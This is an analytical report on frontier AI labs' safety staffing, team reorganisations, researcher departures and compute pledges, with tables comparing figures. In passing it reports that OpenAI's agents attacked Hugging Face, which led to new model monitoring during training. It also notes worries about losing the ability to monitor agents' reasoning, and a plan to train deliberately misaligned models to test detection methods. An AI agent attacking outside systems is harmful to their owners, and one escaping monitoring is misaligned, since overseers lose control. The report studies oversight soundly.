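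Anthropic's safety teams have certainly grown, since even Glass.ai's count of its safety staff is about three times the size of the whole company in April 2022. Some of the growth came from OpenAI. Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic after Superalignment closed, though Scandinaro later moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. When a safety researcher changes labs, their old lab loses their work, although the industry as a whole doesn't. This affects risk because a researcher at Anthropic can publish methods that OpenAI might use but can't check OpenAI's unreleased models.

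### Separate teams and embedded staff

Defenders of the closures argue that safety staff do more good when they work alongside the people who build the models. A biologist who sits with the training team could object to a dataset before training starts, whereas a separate team might first see the finished model shortly before launch. The Next Web wrote that central teams can also become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". It added that many security organisations have embedded their staff for this reason and considered it an improvement.

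Critics worry that the biologist has a reason to keep quiet about an objection that would delay the product if the same manager is responsible for the launch date and her next promotion. A separate team has its own manager, who can take the objection to senior executives without going through the people who want to launch. The Next Web also argued that a named team gives regulators, reporters and staff someone to hold responsible afterwards.

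OpenAI's July 2026 change doesn't fit neatly into either model. Safety Systems still exists and has a head, so its staff aren't simply scattered among product teams. But Glaese now manages both research and safety, so she can settle a disagreement between them without it reaching anyone above her. This is more concerning because Chen's memo justified the merger partly by pointing to faster releases, and a safety team is most likely to ask for a delay when releases speed up.

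OpenAI's history offers limited support for keeping separate safety teams. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all", and OpenAI reassigned him anyway. Another former employee said that information about safety procedures was so divided between groups that it was hard to know what the company had promised or who was working on it. Both were describing a period when Preparedness was a recognised team. Both had left OpenAI, but if their accounts are accurate, being a formal team didn't give Preparedness much power.

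A team's independence depends partly on whether its members can disagree without losing their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

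OpenAI's research leaders said that an investigation had found breaches of the company's policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Outsiders can't check either version, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Even if OpenAI is right, staff who don't know what the policies allow may become more careful about what they tell outside evaluators, whether they work in a separate team or an embedded one.

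A board committee can provide safety oversight that doesn't depend on an employee's manager. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the full board on critical safety decisions. Altman was among its first members, but by that September he had left, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was due to become chair. The three researchers addressed their open letter partly to this committee. However, a committee can act only on the information it receives, and it meets far less often than engineers make decisions about training.

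On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside groups that test AI models or study how they work. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

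Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge to give them the same access as employees. The evaluators don't depend on OpenAI for promotion, which is their main advantage over staff. But they leave after a few months, so they would struggle to notice a loss of staff or attention that took years.

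A lab could combine these arrangements by embedding most of its safety staff and keeping a small separate group with a direct line to the board. The embedded staff would catch problems early, and the separate group could object when managers ignored those problems. This would cost more than either arrangement alone. OpenAI has recently moved mostly toward a single line of management.

### Telling a reorganisation from a cut

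The best evidence would be a count of the people doing the same work before a closure and about a year later. A count on the day of the closure would show little, because transferred staff stay in the total until they leave. For Superalignment and related work, Kokotajlo's estimate suggests a substantial cut. For Mission Alignment, the only count is from before the closure. For Preparedness, OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the number of staff working on each subject in June and December 2026.

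The people also need to keep doing safety work. Seven employees who move to product teams may use their safety knowledge every day, or may spend their time on ordinary engineering. Time records would show which, and the kind of computing logs that Dean and Larsen proposed would show whether the transferred researchers still use chips for safety experiments.

Outsiders can use OpenAI's next system cards to check whether the Preparedness work has survived the reorganisation. It has if the cards contain the same tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-improvement as before July 2026, run as thoroughly and by the same deadlines. If tests disappear or become shallower, the reorganisation was probably a cut, even if nobody lost a job. This check works less well for long-term research such as Superalignment's, which doesn't have to produce anything before a launch.

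The remaining question is who can stop a release. The Next Web proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it. That would test the company's openness more than the strength of its safety teams. A better test would compare safety staff's recommendations with executives' decisions. If embedded researchers asked for delays and got them as often as the old team did, critics would have much less reason to object to the change. OpenAI has not published a record of these recommendations and decisions from before or after the change.

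## Who left, and what do the departures show?

Most well-known departures of safety staff have been from OpenAI. A group left the company in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic, and in 2024 OpenAI lost the people who led most of its work on long-term risks. In 2026 people left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several warned publicly that the labs were moving too fast.

The 2024 departures very probably left OpenAI with fewer researchers on long-term risks, at least for a time. The 2026 departures are much weaker evidence that any lab cut its safety effort, because outsiders don't know how many people leave in an ordinary year or how many of them are replaced. Some of the best-known people who left didn't work on safety.

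### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left in 2020 and went on to co-found Anthropic. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Anthropic's founders cited concerns about governance when they left. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, cites a book by the journalist Karen Hao in which the siblings accuse Altman of "gaslighting" people around him.

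OpenAI lost its head of safety policy, but the field as a whole probably gained, since Anthropic now employs at least 119 safety staff by Glass.ai's count. However, if competition from Anthropic makes the other labs move faster, the extra safety researchers may not make up for that.

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote on X that he had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His Superalignment co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, wrote much more mildly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

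Farewell messages like Sutskever's are a poor guide to what people think. Nolan reported that, before leaving, Sutskever had said Altman was not the person who should have "the finger on the button for AGI". NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* states that he left over disagreements about safety research. That is plausible, but his public statement didn't mention any disagreements.

Leike went to Anthropic, as John Schulman did that August. Miles Brundage and Lilian Weng also left OpenAI before the end of the year. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded Weng, according to Stan.

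### Kokotajlo's estimate

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16 in 2024. His is the only public estimate of how many people such a wave of departures removed. He counted people who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI and left out staff who made current products safer. Some of the 16 had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

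Goldman named ten of the people who left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another safety researcher who resigned that year, bring the total to twelve. If Kokotajlo counted all twelve, most of his 14 departures can be named, so that number is credible. His starting figure of 30 is harder to check, because OpenAI has never published a list of who worked on AGI safety.

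Kokotajlo acknowledged that he couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that many did so because they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI but not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what it published.

OpenAI initially didn't respond to Goldman, but a day later a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. In the reported statement, the spokesperson didn't dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or give others.

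Ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain fourteen departures from a group of 30 in eight months. If 15% of staff leave in a normal year, the group would lose about three people in that time, and even at 30% it would lose about six.

There is more disagreement about how much the loss mattered. AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought fears about AGI were overhyped, so they would presumably have seen little harm in a smaller AGI safety group. But Goldman pointed out that AGI safety researchers had also developed some of the most effective ways to control current models. Their departure could therefore have weakened work that even the sceptics valued.

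### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a letter warning that the "world is in peril". He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Landymore noted in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that the letter gave few specifics.

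That same week, OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig announced in a New York Times essay that she had resigned over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote that people tell the chatbot about their medical fears and relationships, and that advertising built on that record could manipulate them (Global News, *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*).

The people who left OpenAI in the summer were more senior, and less was said about why they left. Besides Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal, the company lost Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. Axios reported these exits alongside those of several commercial executives, as part of a reorganisation ahead of OpenAI's expected IPO.

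One source told Axios that the company was finally clearing out underperforming leaders, though the source may have meant only the commercial executives. If the source also meant the safety leaders, and was right, replacing them could improve safety work, whereas losing strong managers would damage it. Readers can't tell from a list of names and dates whether the managers who left were weak or strong.

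Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how high the stakes were, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed they had to build superintelligence before a less responsible rival did (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

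But Coxon was a capabilities researcher, not a safety researcher. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and then a few months at Anthropic. So his departure, if anything, slightly raised the share of Anthropic's staff working on safety.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in early October, had worked much closer to safety, leading the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with major launches. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company had "thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer worked as AI grew more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

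OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson's complaint was about care and pace, so hiring more safety staff might not have resolved it.

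The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that month should be counted among the departures, although they didn't choose to leave. Mikita Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property, according to The Indian Express. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* compares the case to that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board.

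### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind had fewer public resignations until September 2026, when two of its researchers announced that they had quit. Bilal Chughtai warned that AI progress might be outpacing alignment research, according to *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Josh Engels had left the AGI safety team about three weeks before his announcement.

Engels, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said he had enjoyed the work but left because he thought there was a "terrifying chance" of immense harm from AI within five years, according to The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026). He turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and stayed in safety research by joining METR, where he plans to study how misalignment arises in training and whether current methods are enough to prevent it.

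Later that month Robert O'Callahan, who worked on tools for chip design at Google, left because he objected to his team's goal of making AI cheaper and faster. He had planned the date well in advance to fit a backpacking trip, and said his exit had nothing to do with the recent run of resignations, but Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reported it as the latest in that run.

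Two co-founders of xAI quit within 24 hours of each other in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cited their departures, along with those of Sharma and Hitzig, as evidence of tension over safety, but reported no reason for either co-founder's exit. There is no good evidence of a wave of safety departures from xAI, but the company may have only two or three safety staff, so few could leave.

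### The reasons people gave

The table lists people who explained their departure in public, with the main reason each gave.

| Person | Work | Left | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI governance, OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost trust in leaders' ability to manage superintelligent AI |
| Jan Leike | Alignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | Products came before safety |
| Mrinank Sharma | Safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside; wanted to write |
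| Zoë Hitzig | Research, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Josh Engels | AGI safety, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | More urgent work at METR |
| Jacob Coxon | Pre-training, Anthropic | September 2026 | Labs racing to build superintelligence |
| Robert O'Callahan | Chip-design tools, Google | September 2026 | Didn't want to speed up AI |
| David Robinson | Safety reports, OpenAI | October 2026 | Too little care between launches |

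People who left OpenAI most often did so because they had lost confidence in its leaders. Kokotajlo, Leike and Robinson all thought the leaders had the wrong priorities, and Saunders compared the company to the Titanic.

Only Leike clearly complained about resources. He warned that OpenAI wasn't investing enough in controlling future systems, according to NDTV, and his team had not received the computing power OpenAI had promised. His departure is the best evidence in the table that a lab gave safety too few resources. The others could all have left even if their labs' safety budgets were rising.

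Engels left for work he thought mattered more. Hitzig left over manipulation of users, which is a serious concern but has little to do with the severe harms that most safety teams work on. Sharma is hard to classify because he criticised the pressures inside Anthropic but also wanted to study poetry.

Coxon and O'Callahan objected to the race itself. They doubted that safety work could keep up with AI at the current speed, so a lab could double its safety staff without answering their objection. Their resignations are evidence about whether labs spend enough on safety, but not much evidence of how much they spend or what share of their total spending it is. This is a change from 2024, when most of the criticism was about OpenAI in particular.

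### Where they went

Like Leike and Schulman, several other former OpenAI staff had joined Anthropic by July 2026, according to Chang (*OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, 2026).

Staff have also moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, including Dylan Scandinaro, who left to lead OpenAI's Preparedness work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* listed him with the researchers Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur among Anthropic's recent departures, and noted that all three seemed to be staying in or around the AI industry. Sharma, however, planned to return to Britain and become "invisible" for a while, which would take him out of the field at least temporarily.

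A researcher who moves to an outside evaluator such as METR can examine models from several companies, as Engels now can, but loses an employee's automatic access.

### Why departures are weak evidence on resourcing

The most important missing figure is the base rate, the share of safety staff who leave in a normal year. Eight safety or ethics staff are publicly known to have left OpenAI between July and October 2026, counting Achiam and the three it fired. That is about 4% of the roughly 200 safety staff Mentat reported. Actual turnover was almost certainly higher, because most people change jobs without press coverage. Without knowing the actual turnover and the base rate, we can't say whether 2026 was an unusually bad year for the company.

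Press coverage makes the problem worse because it favors researchers who leave with a warning about extinction over those who leave for a shorter commute. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, and that calls from AI executives for a slowdown added to it. New York Magazine then ran a cover feature on people who had quit in protest, as Mowshowitz noted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Journalists had more reason to report resignations in late September than in August, so a rise in reported exits may partly reflect increased coverage.

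Coverage also misses critics who leave quietly. Landymore wrote that before the economics researcher Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, he sent colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research critical of AI. He didn't publicize his resignation, so a count of protest resignations could easily leave him out.

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged departing staff from criticising the company, and some kept quiet as a result. Kokotajlo was unusual in refusing to sign one. A polite farewell from before the change is therefore weak evidence that the person was satisfied, and some of the apparent growth in criticism since then may come from people saying what they would previously have kept to themselves.

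Many worried staff stay, including two who lead safety teams at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that concern was greater among more senior employees (Nolan).

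More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later fired, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all frontier lab staff. Even if the true share was half that, worried employees who have stayed far outnumber those who have resigned in protest. Resignations are therefore a poor measure of both staff concern and spending.

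Finally, a lab can lose prominent people while it adds to its safety effort. About two weeks after its November 2026 IPO, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. That is many times the number of safety staff known to have left Anthropic in 2026. The reassigned employees may have less safety experience than Sharma did, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but anyone who followed only the resignations would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic's safety effort was shrinking.

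### What a fair comparison would need

No frontier lab appears to have published retention data for its safety staff. A lab could extend the before-and-after count suggested for closed teams to all its safety staff, and report separately how many moved to product teams, resigned or were dismissed.

The lab would then need to calculate the same departure rate for its other technical staff. If 20% of safety researchers and 20% of the engineers who train models left in a year, the cause is probably the job market or the company as a whole. If only 8% of those engineers left, something about safety work in particular was driving people away. The lab could also compare its rate with earlier years, as long as it kept the definition fixed.

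New hires and experience also matter. A team of 100 that loses 20 people and hires 40 has grown, but it may be weaker for a while if those who left included most of its senior researchers.

Share ownership complicates comparisons of departures between years, because staff usually receive their shares over time and may wait for them before resigning. Coxon left about two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, according to NDTV, which made his protest more costly and so more credible. Other employees may have waited for the IPO. If many safety staff leave Anthropic in 2027, it may be partly because they can finally afford to, so the comparison should include engineers who hold similar amounts of stock.

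## How much compute and money did labs promise to safety, and how much did they give?

In 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it then had on controlling future AI, but the team it set up to do this received far less. No frontier lab has since published figures that show whether safety's share of compute has risen or fallen. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a number in September 2026, but Anthropic's is a share of its research compute at one moment, while OpenAI's is the size of a change. The amount of compute used for safety has very probably risen anyway, because total compute has grown so fast. As far as the public record shows, no lab has disclosed its total safety spending in dollars.

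### The wording of OpenAI's pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. It promised that over the following four years it would put a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" into superintelligence alignment, meaning how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

The team's plan depended on vast amounts of compute. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it at large scale to do the rest of the work. It also planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods could detect them.

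The phrase "to date" limits the pledge to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but many people left it out. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, told its newsletter readers that the team had 20% of OpenAI's compute. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to include chips it had yet to buy.

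### What the team received

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team anything close to the promised 20%, citing about six people familiar with the team's work. The team's regular quarterly budget was far below that, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings.

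Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had delayed the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's trouble getting compute worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including the team's co-leader Ilya Sutskever, briefly fired Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If that source is right, OpenAI never built the pledge into its budget, and the boardroom fight can't be the main explanation for the shortage. Several sources also said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win it more compute, which wouldn't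 have been necessary if the 20% allocation had been binding.

The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. However, Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". His account matches theirs, which makes the main claim credible.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Because older chips do less work per hour, a count of chip-hours would overstate what the team could do.

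### How much compute did OpenAI actually promise?

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

The difference is large because OpenAI's compute was growing. Let S be the compute that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply in a year. If OpenAI's total compute started at S and grew 2.5-fold a year, a rate assumed for illustration, its total in the fourth year would be 2.5³ ≈ 15.6 times S. The table shows the share of each year's total that the team would have received under each schedule.

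| Year from July 2023 | Total compute | 5% of S every year | 20% of S every year | 1% of S for three years, then 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.5S | 2% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 6.25S | 0.8% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 15.6S | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Even if OpenAI had fully kept the most generous of these versions, safety's guaranteed share would have fallen from 20% to a little over 1%. If compute had grown fourfold a year, the rate at which Epoch thinks Anthropic's compute spending is rising, the share would have fallen to 0.3%. A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would have expected 3.1S in the fourth year, about sixty times the 0.05S in the least generous version.

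I think 20% of S every year is a more natural reading than 5%. If a company dedicates a fifth of its chips to a project for four years, we would normally expect it to leave them there the whole time.

The 1–2% reported by The New Yorker would satisfy only the last column of the table in the first year. If that is a share of OpenAI's larger total in early 2024, it could equal up to 5% of S, which would just meet the 5% schedule. OpenAI could therefore argue that it hasn't broken the literal promise, since the four years don't end until July 2027. But the team expected to have the compute while it was doing the research, and OpenAI closed the team after ten months.

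### Who was the compute for?

OpenAI gave a different account of the pledge in a 2024 letter to US senators. It said it had pledged to spend at least a fifth of the compute it had secured on AI safety over several years. It also said it had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, and that it was still upholding it.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so it never reserved all the compute for that team.

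The letter broadened the promise from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general, which the announcement doesn't support. The announcement described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation, as existing work that the new team's research would add to. Under the letter's definition, OpenAI could count filters for ChatGPT towards a promise about systems that don't exist yet. The letter also replaced four years with "a multi-year period", which removes the deadline.

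OpenAI's leaders had reasons to prefer the broader definition. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. That could be a good use of safety compute, but it differs from the one OpenAI announced. The letter gave the senators no figure for checking compute use under either definition.

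### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, EconoTimes reported. The company had discussed reserving compute for safety as one way to control the pace of AI development, but the 6% estimate doesn't commit it to doing so.

The 6% estimate omits some alignment research that also makes Claude more useful, because Anthropic classified work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. The total excludes the chips that serve customers, and so presumably the classifiers that screen customers' requests for misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also cautioned that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute.

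One Anthropic project shows how cheap safety research can be. In April 2026 the company gave nine AI agents an open-ended safety problem. They recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The agents ran for more than 800 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Based on Epoch's estimate of its compute spending, Anthropic spent that much about every 14 seconds in the third quarter of 2026.

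A low share of compute doesn't prove that a lab neglects safety, but some safety research does need many chips. OpenAI's Superalignment team kept asking for more, and OpenAI has written that labs are well placed to do the alignment research that needs frontier models and significant compute.

Reuters described the higher figure, 12%, as safety's share of the compute for research that AI systems carry out themselves. If that is correct, AI-run research can't account for more than about half of Anthropic's research compute, or safety's overall share would exceed 6%. If AI-run research accounted for a quarter, safety would get only 4% of the remaining research compute.

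A single week is also a small sample. If Anthropic started a large training run that doubled its research compute, safety's share would drop from 6% to 3% even if safety research used as much compute as before. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if the labs coordinated on slowing down. Weekly figures over a longer period would show whether the share changes with training runs, with company policy, or hardly at all.

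### OpenAI's shift of 5–10%

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company had moved 5–10% of its computing resources from training new models to safety work, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*. HeadTopics was summarising a Breitbart article, so the figure is third-hand and the exact wording may have changed. It is consistent with Altman's remark in August that "We've shifted a lot of compute", which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

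Chen's statement covers how much of OpenAI's compute moved to safety, but not safety's total share. The new share would be 7% if safety had 2% before and gained another 5%, or 20% if it had 10% and gained another 10%. Both are compatible with the statement, which also doesn't indicate how long the change will last.

The size of the shift can still be compared with Anthropic's 6%. In February Chen said that long-term, foundational research accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). If research takes between half and all of OpenAI's compute, a shift of 5–10% of the total equals 5–20% of research compute. The shift alone would then be about one to three times Anthropic's whole safety share. But Anthropic used a strict definition of safety work, and the reports of Chen's statement give no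 definition.

Some of the shifted compute may be going to monitoring. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced new controls, including more use of AI models to monitor other models during training and testing. It said these would add an average of 20% to the compute needed for some aspects of training, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI is not passing this cost on to customers while it prepares to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

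This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. If the affected training used a quarter of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would use 5% of the total, and if it used half, 10%. Those numbers match Chen's range, so both statements could describe largely the same chips, though OpenAI hasn't said so. This monitoring is safety work, but it grows automatically with training and doesn't provide extra compute for research on aligning future systems.

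The shift could also let OpenAI claim that it has kept its 2023 promise. Assuming the same 2.5-fold growth, 5% of OpenAI's compute in the fourth year is about 0.8S. If OpenAI kept up the shift for that whole year, it would supply as much compute as using 20% of S in each of the four years would in total. The claim holds only if monitoring and other near-term safety work count, and the compute would arrive at the end of the four years in which OpenAI had hoped to solve the problem.

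### How could the figures be made comparable?

The public figures measure different work against different totals.

| Figure | Work it covers | Total it refers to | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (OpenAI's pledge) | Superintelligence alignment, later "AI safety" | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years |
| 1–2% (The New Yorker, from Tech Brew) | The Superalignment team | OpenAI's computing power, date unclear | 2023–24 |
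| 6% (Anthropic) | Safety research, without dual-purpose work | AI research compute | 13–20 July 2026 |
| 5–10% (HeadTopics) | Extra safety work, undefined | OpenAI's computing resources | By September 2026 |
| 20% (Fortune) | Monitoring and other new controls | Some aspects of training | From August 2026 |

The logging system that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 would fix much of this. A company would count all its chips in a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents, so that old hardware would not count the same as new. It would then log each job as research, serving customers, internal use of its models, or monitoring.

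AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs, counting any job that improved capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helped safety. The company would separately estimate how much compute sat idle, including spare machines and new racks it hadn't started using.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a compute breakdown. Capabilities research takes 64%, other research 4%, and classifiers that check for misuse 4%. Serving customers takes 19%, and another 2% serves customers in a way that also feeds back into training. The remaining 7% is idle.

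If we treat the other research as safety work, this company could truthfully report that safety research gets 4% of all compute, that it gets about 6% of research compute (4 out of 68), or that safety gets 8% of all compute with the classifiers included. A trend that started with the 4% figure and ended with the 8% figure would show safety's share doubling when nothing had changed. The 6% matches Anthropic's figure, but Dean and Larsen made up the numbers to illustrate the format, so the match isn't evidence about any lab.

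The proposal is designed to cap capabilities work, which limits its use for measuring safety effort. A company that wanted to show its safety effort would need to list work that serves both safety and capabilities separately, so that readers could calculate a low and a high estimate. It would also need to separate safety work from harmless product development, which also isn't capabilities research.

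Westover and Sheffield suggest that if their definition proves too hard to apply, regulators could drop the exemption for narrow safety activities and count them as capabilities work. That might make a cap easier to enforce, but it would make the published totals useless for measuring safety. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which is reasonable when the goal is to slow AI progress, but a measure of safety effort that did the same would leave out projects like Anthropic's $18,000 experiment.

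Outsiders would need a way to check the totals. Dean and Larsen want companies to report about every two weeks, describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, estimate their own error rate and let an outside auditor verify the result. Anthropic dropped the check of its compute allocation that METR had planned, so nobody outside the company is known to have confirmed the 6%. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says evaluators' access is limited partly because labs want to protect their intellectual property. Records of what runs on a lab's chips are among its most sensitive information.

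One proposal is for labs to give safety a 25% share. To reach 25% of research compute, Anthropic would have to raise its 6% share about fourfold. In Dean and Larsen's example, 25% of research compute would be 17% of all compute, and 25% of all compute would be more than a third of research compute, so a target needs to specify which total it refers to. Whether 25% is the right level is a separate question that depends on models of the best safety share.

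### Safety spending in money

Only a few individual sums are public as evidence of how much money labs spend on safety. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research that the UK AI Security Institute created. OpenAI said the grant helped make the fund one of the largest of its kind.

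HeadTopics cites Anthropic's share prospectus as showing that new models bring in most of the revenue at AI companies, which makes delaying a model expensive, but reports no safety budget from it. Investors would need other information to work out how much Anthropic spends on safety.

Anthropic's safety research may have used roughly $200 million to $400 million of compute in the third quarter of 2026, or $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion at an annual rate. This estimate starts from Epoch's figure of nearly $10 billion for the company's total compute spending that quarter. It assumes that research took between one-third and two-thirds of the total, and that safety's share of research compute in the July week was typical.

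In 2023 Anthropic spent an estimated $433 million on compute for all purposes. Even if half of that had gone to safety, its 2026 rate of spending on safety compute would be about four to seven times higher. That spending has therefore almost certainly risen. The estimate doesn't show whether safety's share of compute rose or fell, because Anthropic hasn't published that share for any year before 2026.

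Safety's share of compute would also understate its share of money if safety work relies more on people than a lab's other research does. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed that companies and outsiders track the capital share of AI research spending, the part spent on things like chips instead of people. Suppose a lab spends 80% of its research budget on chips and 20% on staff. If safety receives 6% of the compute and 15% of the staff spending, it receives 7.8% of the money.

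As chips take up more of the budget, that overall figure moves closer to 6%, even if the lab keeps hiring safety researchers at the same rate as other staff. A lab could correct for this by publishing safety's share of pay and of compute side by side. Dean and Larsen recommend that compute disclosures eventually go into companies' financial filings, where executives would be liable for false numbers. Safety pay could go in the same filings.

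## Has testing before release become shorter or shallower?

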